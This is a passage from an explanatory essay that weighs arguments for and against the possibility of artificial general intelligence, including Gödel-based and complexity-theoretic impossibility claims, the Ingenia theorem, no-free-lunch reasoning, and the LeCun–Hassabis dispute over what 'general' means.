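Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But if no adequate mathematical model of the world is possible, the brain must cope with a changing world without one. The brain is a physical system, so the argument needs a further reason why a machine could not do the same. The claim that brains are unprepared is also an exaggeration. Evolution shaped them over hundreds of millions of years, and parents and schools train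 them for another twenty. This preparation gives people an inductive bias that works well in new situations. It is fair to doubt that engineers can give a machine one as good, but that is an engineering question that mathematics does not settle.

Simon puts a similar objection as a dilemma about what it means for people to cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, people don't cope, and AGI does not need to either. If it means muddling through with rough and often mistaken approximations, computers can already help, since computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

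In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) sets out the argument from coping premise by premise to attack it. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had made no such argument in their book, and agreed that Simon's version was flawed. That leaves them relying on the claim that nobody can emulate the brain.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, distinguishes two senses of "impossible" in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). What he calls the Epistemic Cannot means that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, while the Logical Cannot means that no mathematics ever could. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first.

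Turing assumed that a program could always tell whether other programs would stop, and derived a contradiction. This rules out every such program, including those that nobody has thought of. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof like this. They go through the known kinds of model and explain why each fails. They say that inventing a new kind would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance would ever come. Rapaport points out that people before calculus could not have imagined it either. He also doubts that the survey of known methods is complete. The book says that there are three types of computable logic, and he lists three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had studied for about forty years.

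Rapaport seems clearly right on this point. The comparison with perpetual motion fails for the same reason. A perpetual motion machine would break a well-tested law of physics, but no comparable law forbids good models of complex systems. That leaves the practical claim that AGI may be extremely difficult to achieve with present methods.

Rapaport also objects that AGI does not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but no human driver has that, and he would rather compare how many serious accidents the cars and human drivers have. They complain that a machine with an inadequate model of language may miss a pun or give a routine answer to a cry for help, but people do both. He thinks a mind may even need incomplete models, because anyone who tried to take account of everything in a room would never reach the door.

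Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument is about perfection. They say that nobody can model even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. Their definitions partly support them. Simon reports that they count a model as adequate if it meets the requirements it was built to meet, and that it may be approximate as long as the errors do not matter for that purpose. So "adequate" does not mean "perfect", contrary to Rapaport's suggestion.

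But this defence weakens the argument, because if adequacy depends on the purpose, nobody can show once and for all that adequate models are impossible. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show it separately for each ability an adult has, and every ability a machine acquires would count against them. They already accept that LLMs get syntax mostly right, although language is one of their main examples of a complex system.

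Complex systems also differ greatly in how well they can be approximated. Simon gives the example of bodies moving under gravity. With three or more bodies, the equations generally have no exact solution and the motion can be chaotic, yet NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. He adds that even NASA cannot predict the weather a month ahead. Nobody knows whether an adult's abilities are closer to the motion of these bodies or to the weather in how well they can be approximated, and it would be surprising if they were all alike.

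### Copying a system and matching an ability

The second premise, that the only way to AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, is probably the weakest. Simon asks what the emulation is for. A forecaster who wants to know where a particular hurricane will land needs a model of that hurricane, and chaos limits how far ahead the model is useful. Someone who only wants a realistic hurricane can simulate one that never existed, with the right winds, eye and spiral of cloud. Chaos hardly matters for this purpose, because the simulation doesn't have to follow the course of a real storm.

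Predicting what a particular person will say next Thursday is like forecasting the real hurricane, and may well be impossible. That could matter to people who hope to live on as a computer copy of themselves, but for AGI, as Rapaport says, a machine only needs to get within the range of human intelligence. He compares the second premise to saying that a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough, which is right about ladders but ignores the other ways of getting there.

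Landgrebe and Smith have a more general argument that does not depend on copying brains. They say that a trained network is also a mathematical model, and that whatever a computer runs is a logic system, so it can never do what a complex system does. Simon thinks this confuses a model with the thing it models. A computer's processor is highly predictable, but a weather simulation running on it can be chaotic. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules, yet often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Simon adds that training a neural network itself has several properties of a complex system. It can be chaotic, and it is non-ergodic because the network can get stuck in one region of possible weights and never visit the others.

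They answer that a program whose output resembles that of a complex system is still not a complex system. This may be true, but only the output matters for the abilities that define AGI. For the argument to work, they would have to name something an adult can do that only a complex system could do, and show why. Their best candidate is responding well to situations that are new in kind, which is close to what Dreyfus thought machines would lack.

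### Constraints at several levels

Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, argues for a more modest conclusion in *What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026). Bakshi claims that general intelligence has to satisfy many separate constraints, which belong to different levels of description and do not reduce to one another. Bakshi uses "reduce" in the sense that the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it in 1974. A payment, for example, can consist of coins, a cheque or a changed number in a bank's database. These have nothing interesting in common physically, so no law of physics can replace what economists say about payments.

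Bakshi examines intelligence from the perspectives of AI research, anthropology, law and economics. A property counts as a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it, it doesn't follow from another constraint, it belongs to a distinct level, and at least two independent fields of study support it. These criteria reduced 30 candidates to 23. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's words connect to something beyond other words. An AI researcher asks whether an LLM's tokens connect to anything but other tokens. An anthropologist observes that people build their concepts by handling the things that words stand for. A lawyer notes that someone whose words had no connection to the shared world could not be a witness or sign a contract, and an economist notes that markets depend on claims about real goods.

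Bakshi concludes that no single advance in design can produce AGI, and that making models larger and training them on more data will not be enough. If the argument is sound, a developer who solved long-term memory would still have most of the work ahead, and a high score on one kind of test would be weak evidence that a system met the other constraints. The argument does not rule out that several advances together could produce a machine that meets them all. Bakshi takes no position on what a general intelligence would have to be made of, and accepts that some of the constraints may reduce to others, or that designs already in development may satisfy them.

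Even the modest conclusion does not quite follow. Two descriptions can be irreducible to each other even when a single cause changes what both describe. A mint makes money by stamping metal, a purely physical process, and nobody has to carry out a second, economic process on each coin. Similarly, as far as anyone knows, a child does not need separate kinds of learning for words, promises and prices. If one method of learning is enough for a child, a single advance in machine learning might satisfy constraints at several levels at once. Irreducibility does not settle whether it would, so that has to be tested by experiment.

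It is also hard to know which constraints are necessary. Humans are the only available example of general intelligence, as Bakshi acknowledges, so it is easy to mistake something people happen to have for something any general intelligence must have. The legal constraints are especially doubtful under the adult-human standard, because a court could refuse to let a machine sign a contract on the basis of its legal status, however well it understood the contract. But Bakshi offers five predictions, each with a type of benchmark and a result that would count against it, so developers can find out whether the constraints are real by trying to build systems that meet them.

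## Attempted proofs from logic and complexity theory

A valid proof that machines cannot match people would make such experiments unnecessary. Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible but do not derive this from a theorem. Other critics start from theorems in logic or in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The main dispute is about what these theorems imply for machine intelligence.

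### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, precise enough that a computer can check every step of a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic is incomplete, which means there is a true statement about whole numbers that it cannot prove.

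He did this by constructing one. He gave every statement and every proof a number, rather as a computer stores text as numbers, so that "the system can prove this statement" became a claim about arithmetic. This let him write a statement, usually called G, that amounts to:

G: This system cannot prove G.

If the system proves G, it can also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is arithmetic once proofs are encoded as numbers. The statement that a proof exists is the negation of G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

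### Lucas, Penrose and the missing premise

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued from this in 1961 that minds are not machines. A computer follows fixed rules, so the arithmetical statements it can prove are those provable in some formal system. Anyone who knows the rules can construct G for that system and see that it is true, although the machine can never prove it. Lucas thought this worked against any machine, so no machine could be equivalent to a human mind. Penrose defended a version of the argument in books of 1989 and 1994, and it is his main reason for thinking the brain uses physics no computer can simulate. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the view that the mind is a computer, still counts the argument among the serious challenges to that view.

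The argument goes wrong when the person "sees" that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a simple system. But to rule out every machine, Lucas has to rule out one whose rules match his own mathematical reasoning. To see that this machine's G is true, he would have to know that his own reasoning is consistent.

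People don't know whether their own reasoning is consistent, and even experts get this wrong. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms. In 1902, when his second volume was already at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Penrose later offered a subtler argument. He assumed that someone knows that their own reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion, and also knows that a particular machine captures it. He derived a contradiction and rejected the assumption about the machine. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the first assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

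Humans, like the machine, can be unable to assert certain truths consistently. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can assert it consistently. It does not follow that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas. Turing had made the related point in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. A second computer that has the first one's G as an extra axiom can prove G in one line.

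Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out AGI under the adult-human standard. Very few adults have constructed a Gödel statement, and a machine that could not prove its own Gödel statement could still keep accounts, learn Portuguese and discover new theorems, as AI systems now do. Gödel's theorem also applies only to systems free of contradictions, so it does not restrict a machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them, as mathematicians do.

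### Learning human behaviour from samples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, so a program for it may exist. But they argue that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. According to ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, van Rooij called the pursuit of AGI "a fool's errand", and Guest said engineers would run out of natural resources long before they got close.

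The argument depends on the idea of an intractable problem. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³, and intractable otherwise. With n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰, which would take roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe at a billion steps a second.

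Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She has perfect data, and a suitable program certainly exists. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

- **Given:** a size limit K, and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as a string of n zeros and ones, with something a human might do in it.
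- **Find:** a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies the condition below. The method needs only a small probability, δ(n), of finding one.

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. If there are four possible behaviours and only one is human-like, that rate is 25 per cent, and A has to do slightly better. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If the required margin over chance is 1/n² and n = 100, a success rate of 25.01 per cent is enough.

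Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this very low standard. They reason that if even this task is intractable, real engineers, who have messy data and higher ambitions, must face a harder one.

### From Perfect-vs-Chance to the Ingenia theorem

The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to an abstract problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Imagine an endless supply of cards. Each has a string x of n zeros and ones on the front and a single digit y, 0 or 1, on the back. Somebody promises that one of two things is true:

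1. Some efficient program, no longer than k, predicts the back from the front every time.
2. No program of that length, efficient or not, predicts it with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case soon becomes negligible as n grows, so the two cases are perfect prediction and prediction practically no better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which case holds. This is hard because a short rule can produce digits that look random to anyone who doesn't know it, as a good cipher does. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, the problem is intractable.

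Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on the cards:

1. Treat the front of each card as a situation and the back as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the method on a sample of cards to get a program A.
3. Test A on fresh cards.
4. Repeat many times and keep the program that scores best.
5. If that program does noticeably better than a coin, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise answer that the second does.

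In the first case a perfect short program exists, so each run has some chance of producing a program that beats the coin. Even if that chance is only 1 in 100, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. In the second case no short program beats the coin noticeably, so the method cannot produce one. Either way, she almost always gets the right answer quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so her fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

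They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like until somebody tests it properly. They say the same of individual abilities such as language and reasoning.

### Bright pictures and dark pictures

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the first step, where the cards replace human behaviour. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn how people behave, not every possible rule linking the two sides of a card. A method could do the first very well without being able to do the second, in which case nothing would follow about Perfect-vs-Chance.

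The reduction works only if the method has to succeed for every distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The appendix to the proof requires this ("regardless of the distribution"), so the theorem is about a universal learner rather than about human behaviour. Researchers have long known that, given standard assumptions, no fast method can learn every efficiently computable rule from examples.

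Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already learn. Suppose Dr Ingenia wants a program that sorts pictures into bright and dark, according to whether their average intensity is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "brightness labels" throughout would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones in a realistic time, which is absurd. The same substitution works for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012.

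Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer. According to Guerzhoy, they consider it important that their distribution is not completely arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate it. This fits their assumption that human thought is a fast computation. But the requirement excludes very little, since a fast process can also generate ciphers, scrambled text and moves that break the rules of chess. Human behaviour has far more structure than that, and the proof does not use this structure. Van Rooij has continued to present the theorem as an established result.

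They also try to explain why AI systems seem to do well. In their view, the systems are wrong in exponentially many situations, and anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like has not tested it critically enough. The first claim rests on the theorem, so it fails if the theorem is not about human behaviour. The second would make the conclusion almost impossible to refute, since any good result could be blamed on bad testing.

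The low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set is also a problem for their argument. A typed message of 100 words takes up about 5,000 bits, and a random string of characters would practically never be a sensible reply to it. An LLM that replied sensibly only one time in ten would still beat chance by an enormous margin. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the difficulty begins with larger situations, because the theorem is about what happens as n grows. But the theorem doesn't specify how large, and the situations that people cope with are finite too. A reader commenting on *Computation Complexity of AGI Design*, a post on the forum LessWrong that makes a similar argument, pointed out that a problem can be hard in this sense and still be easy except in extremely large cases. The post's author agreed that human-level AI might therefore be feasible.

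### Hard in general, easy in particular

The Ingenia theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. To draw a conclusion about AGI from it, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

Suppose a couple have to seat their wedding guests at two tables, following rules such as "Ann, Bob and Carol must not all sit together". When each rule involves three guests, nobody knows a method that stays fast for every possible guest list, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. But if each rule involves only two guests, such as "Ann and Bob must not sit together", there is a simple method. The couple put Ann at the first table and work out where the rules force other guests to sit. If this leads to a contradiction, they try her at the second table. Otherwise, they keep those places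 and repeat the process with a guest who has no seat. They would be foolish to give up because seating plans are hard in general, without first checking which kind of rules they have.

Problems in nature can also be easier than the general case. In standard mathematical models, predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids will fold is intractable in the worst case, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* attributes this to the fact that living things use only a small, very regular subset of the possible chains, which hardly resembles the worst cases. AlphaFold could learn the regularities from known proteins.

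*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a similar pattern more widely. If P = NP, a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, which would make many hard problems tractable. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. The post argues that AI and other advances are nevertheless already bringing most of the good consequences of P = NP, while secret codes remain unbreakable. Code-makers choose their problems to be as hard as possible, but nobody designed human behaviour to be hard to learn, and people have good reason to make themselves predictable to each other, for example when they teach children to speak.

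### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A more recent theorem goes back to Gödel, but with the missing premise stated openly. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that can either answer a question or say "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people **trust** it if they assume that it is accurate.
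- It is a **human-level reasoner** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three. Their simplest example is a program that is about the system itself. Call the system A, and suppose for now that it always replies and always gives the same reply to the same question. The program does this:

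1. Ask A whether this program always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", run for ever.
3. If A gives any other reply, stop.

If A answers "yes", the program runs forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes", so the program stops. "No" would then also be wrong, so A has to say "don't know". Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program stops, which solves a problem that A cannot solve. Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof also covers systems that use chance or sometimes fail to reply.

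Giving A more time does not help much. For any T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct another program that does not stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A has to run for almost T steps before it can safely give that answer. Retraining A to handle this program doesn't help either, because the new version has the same problem with a different program.

The theorem leaves three ways out:

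| Property given up | What is still possible |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A trusted human-level reasoner that is sometimes wrong |
| Trust | A human-level reasoner that is never wrong, though nobody assumes so |
| Human-level reasoning | A trusted system that is never wrong but says "don't know" to some problems people can solve |

AGI belongs in the first row, as does every competent professional. People trust doctors they know to be fallible, and a machine that made about as many mistakes as a good doctor could meet the adult-human standard. Turing made a similar point in a 1947 lecture. He accepted that a machine required to be infallible could not also be intelligent, but noted that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

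Even the third row is less restrictive than it sounds. To count as a human-level reasoner, a system must have a chance of solving every problem that any human can provably solve, which no individual adult can do. A system that failed only on programs about itself would not meet this definition, but it could still outperform everyone at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system might solve a vast number of interesting problems.

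The example doesn't show that humans have a special power either. People can solve the problem because they are not A and they assume that A is accurate. A second computer with the same assumption could reach the same conclusion. A is in the same position as Lucas faced with Whiteley's sentence. Panigrahy and Sharan state that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from all machine reasoning.

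Their result has more practical importance for people who want guarantees, because it extends to other questions about what programs do, including whether a program will ever do something harmful. A company cannot have an AI software inspector that never makes a mistake, has everyone's trust and certifies every program that a human could prove safe. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result even for systems that give probabilities and only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth.

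### What a valid proof would need

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke. The Gödel argument is about what machines can compute at all, and the Ingenia theorem is about what they can learn from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of other arguments are also ultimately about learning, so a successful proof would probably have to be about learning too.

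A proof that machines cannot feasibly learn human-like behaviour would first need a precise description of the human ability in question. The proof would have to use some mathematical fact about that behaviour, or it would apply equally to a task like assigning brightness labels. The description could be incomplete, because it would be enough to show that human behaviour includes some family of tasks that no feasible method can learn.

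A proof would have to find a task that adults can do but that a machine could not learn from the kind of evidence available to it. One candidate is following algorithms. With pen and paper, people can in principle carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results look random to an observer. Whether a machine can learn to do the same may depend on its training data. If the data include the written steps, the algorithm may be easy to learn. If they leave out something essential, the task may be impossible for any learner, human or machine. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, random key that is used only once.

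The proof would also need to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions a learning method makes about its problem. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems, so any success at learning depends on assumptions that suit the problem. Engineers often build suitable assumptions into their systems. For example, convolutional networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, assume that a shape means much the same wherever it appears in a picture. To prove that machines cannot learn human abilities, somebody would have to show that engineers could not feasibly find a good enough bias. Guerzhoy accepts that they may never find one, but knows of no proof that they can't.

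Such a proof is harder to imagine because children learn to behave like the people around them, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including theirs. Evolution gives children a helpful inductive bias, but the DNA a child inherits contains less than a gigabyte of information, so any genetic part of this bias must be fairly compact. A valid proof would have to show why engineers could not discover a substitute for it.

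## The case that general intelligence is the wrong target

Some critics of AGI expect machines to become very capable, but think "general intelligence" is the wrong goal for engineers because it misdescribes what people have. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In February 2026 he set out the argument with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

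### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

The argument starts with evolution, which adapted people to survive in the physical world. People find it easy to walk across a cluttered room and hard to play chess. For computers the reverse is true, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox. Tasks feel easy to people because their ancestors needed to do them, not necessarily because the tasks are simple.

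Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen to answer the objection that people are general because they can train for almost anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, represents the most that human training can achieve at chess. Yet the best computer programs play far better, and it is not particularly hard to write one that would beat him. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. On a December 2025 podcast, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun explained that strong play depends on searching through many possible continuations, and people lack the speed and memory to do this. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, the next four turns can go in some 810,000 ways.

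On this view, people don't notice how narrow they are because they cannot see their own blind spots. Fast Company (2025) quotes LeCun as saying that we are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", and that there are many we cannot imagine.

The chess example shows that human skill falls well short of the highest possible level. It doesn't show that human skill is narrow, because generality is the range of things someone can do, and the program that beats Carlsen can do little else. The blind spots are a better argument, but people find some of them. Nobody can navigate by echoes as well as a bat, yet people have worked out how bats do it, and ships carry sonar. There may be other problems that no human could discover, even with instruments, but it is hard to see how engineers could aim at those.

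### Three breakfasts

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with breakfast. Every morning somebody gets a bowl of oatmeal and guesses beforehand whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only what the earlier bowls were like. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Suppose one person always guesses "tasty", and another guesses "tasty" on the first day and then copies the day before:

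| What happens | Wrong guesses if always "tasty" | Wrong guesses if copying the day before |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Both are wrong half the time, and so is anyone following any other rule, such as always expecting the opposite of what happened the day before.

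This happens because the table gives all eight histories equal weight. Whatever the bowls have been like so far, half of the histories still possible continue with a tasty bowl and half with a bad one. Even after a hundred tasty breakfasts in a row, the next would be as likely to be bad as tasty. Averaging equally over all possible problems therefore means assuming that the past carries no information about the future, which would make learning impossible.

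Now suppose the kitchen buys its oats in sacks, so the quality changes at most once in three days. This rules out TNT and NTN. Over the other six histories, the person who always guesses "tasty" is still wrong 9 times in 18. The one who guesses the same as the day before is wrong only 7 times, and the one who guesses the opposite is wrong 11 times. When the world has some structure, a rule that fits it does better.

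Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that nobody should read the theorems as a case for weighting all problems equally. But he also warns that pointing out that real problems are not all equally likely isn't enough. If a cook alternated good and bad oats, for example, some sequences would be likelier than others, but a rule predicting that each day's oats will match the previous day's would always be wrong. Anyone defending a learning method has to show that it suits the problems that actually arise.

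In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that many real problems share structure that a single learner can exploit. They measure this structure with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Real data are much simpler than nearly all possible data, which have no pattern and so can't be produced by a program much shorter than the data. For example, a rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions is a list of about a million bits, and fewer than one in 500,000 of these rules can be shortened by even 20 bits.

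Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column. They then trained a type of network designed for photographs on these pictures. The pictures had no shapes and neighbouring pixels were unrelated, yet the network made good predictions. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards simple patterns, which is useful for flight delays as well as for photographs. They also found that GPT-3, an early LLM, gave much lower probabilities to number sequences that came from more complicated formulas.

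According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the theorem shows only that every method that learns from data alone has a bias, and that each such method fails on some problem where another method succeeds. That rules out a universal learner, but not one that can master everything an adult can learn, since the human brain can already do that.

### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew the same distinction in December 2025, after LeCun had dismissed the concept of general intelligence on the podcast. According to The Decoder, he replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he said a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately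 Turing machines. He also thought the chess example missed how amazing it was that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all, as well as science and the 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have limited time, memory and attention, and that within those limits they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

They are right that the comparison with Turing machines doesn't help much, since it applies just as well to a laptop. But their answer is too broad. Almost all possible problems are like the million-bit rules with no pattern, which any machine could only memorise. If humans are specialists because they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, then every machine we ever build will be a specialist too, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from a pocket calculator. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is stronger, because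 it concerns what people achieved with the time and memory they actually had.

Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. *Response to Blake Richards*, a blog post answering a neuroscientist who had also used the no-free-lunch theorem against AGI, distinguishes "general as in not specific" from "general as in universal". The first sense allows exceptions, as in "Boston has nice weather in general", which can be true even if it snows in March. The second does not, as in a general proof in mathematics. LeCun denies that people are general in the second sense, and Hassabis can agree while insisting that they are general in the first.

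Hassabis and LeCun also both said at Davos in January 2026 that the LLMs of the day were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). Their expectations differ more. The Decoder later reported that Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, while LeCun denied that current AI was intelligent at all. In the same report, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead work on Google's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called the current models AGI.

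Even if everybody stopped using the word "general", people would still disagree about whether to build one system that can do many things or many systems that each do one thing very well.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns something new.

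Some critics of pursuing general intelligence expect specialised systems to do best because resources are limited. They think, for example, that different AIs should predict how proteins fold and do the laundry. If developers spread a fixed amount of energy over more tasks, each task gets less. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, when the tasks require conflicting changes to the same weights.

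That is sensible advice for someone who only needs to fold proteins, but it is less convincing as an objection to AGI, because an adult's skills overlap a great deal. Someone who has learned to read can use that skill to study law or follow a recipe. *Response to Blake Richards* adds that a general system need not fold the proteins itself. It could download AlphaFold, or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, read the textbooks and try to invent it. Designing a machine to fold proteins takes many of the same skills as designing one to direct traffic, even though the two tasks have little in common.

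Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a generalist might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts. Some large models already work this way, sending each piece of text through only some of their weights. Such a model would still be one system, and the adult-human standard does not restrict a system's internal design.

SAI is also more ambitious than AGI, the goal it would replace, because a system with SAI must be able to learn to beat humans at everything they do, while an AGI only has to match an adult. SAI does not clearly meet the standards its proponents apply to other definitions, either. They reject OpenAI's definition because checking it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks. But somebody has to choose the tasks used to measure how fast a system learns, and they admit they have not defined which tasks count as useful.

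Their emphasis on learning is still a good idea. The artificial clerk with no lasting memory meets OpenAI's definition, but it would do badly on any test of how quickly it learned a new job.

### What "human-level" refers to

"Human-level" may be an even looser term than "general". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it refers to no definite property. People differ in ability, upbringing, education and the tools they can use, so there is no single level for a machine to reach. How competent someone looks also depends on the task, so a good tax lawyer would look incompetent at herding reindeer.

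Majumdar's alternative is to define generality only relative to a set of tasks, a method of scoring, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. In simplified notation:

generality of A = E[score of A on task τ, within budget B], with τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system and μ is the task distribution, which specifies how often each task comes up. The result can change completely with μ, since an examiner could set a test consisting only of tasks the system cannot do. A smaller change can also be enough to make the system fail. If it may fail at most 5 per cent of its tasks, and there is any task it cannot do, an examiner can make it fail by replacing 6 per cent of the test with that task.

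Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes to the test can have this effect, but the proof does not show that. If the system fails only 1 per cent of the original tasks, changing less than 4 per cent of the test cannot push the system over the limit.

The adult-human standard survives this argument, although it depends on some conventions. Driving tests face the same difficulty because drivers vary enormously and nobody has an official list of all the situations they might meet. Examiners choose a route, a few manoeuvres and a pass mark. The licence is still worth having, even if someone who passed in Leeds might not cope with icy roads in Siberia.

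Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar when they choose to weight their ten abilities equally. Other weights would have changed GPT-5's score, and so how close it seems to general intelligence. But the weights don't affect whether a system qualifies, because full marks on all ten abilities would give a score of 100 per cent under any weighting.

People can still reasonably disagree about which tools the machine may use and how long it may take. A blind professor would score less than 100 per cent, so the score is better as a checklist for machines than as a measure of a person's intelligence. These problems will cause arguments about machines close to the threshold, but not about machines far below it, such as a pocket calculator.

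### Six traps

A precise definition would not satisfy critics who think that the goal itself does harm. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse:

- In the illusion of consensus, people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, for example, while a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied it to at least $100 billion in profits.
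- Supercharging bad science means making claims too vague to test, as when researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
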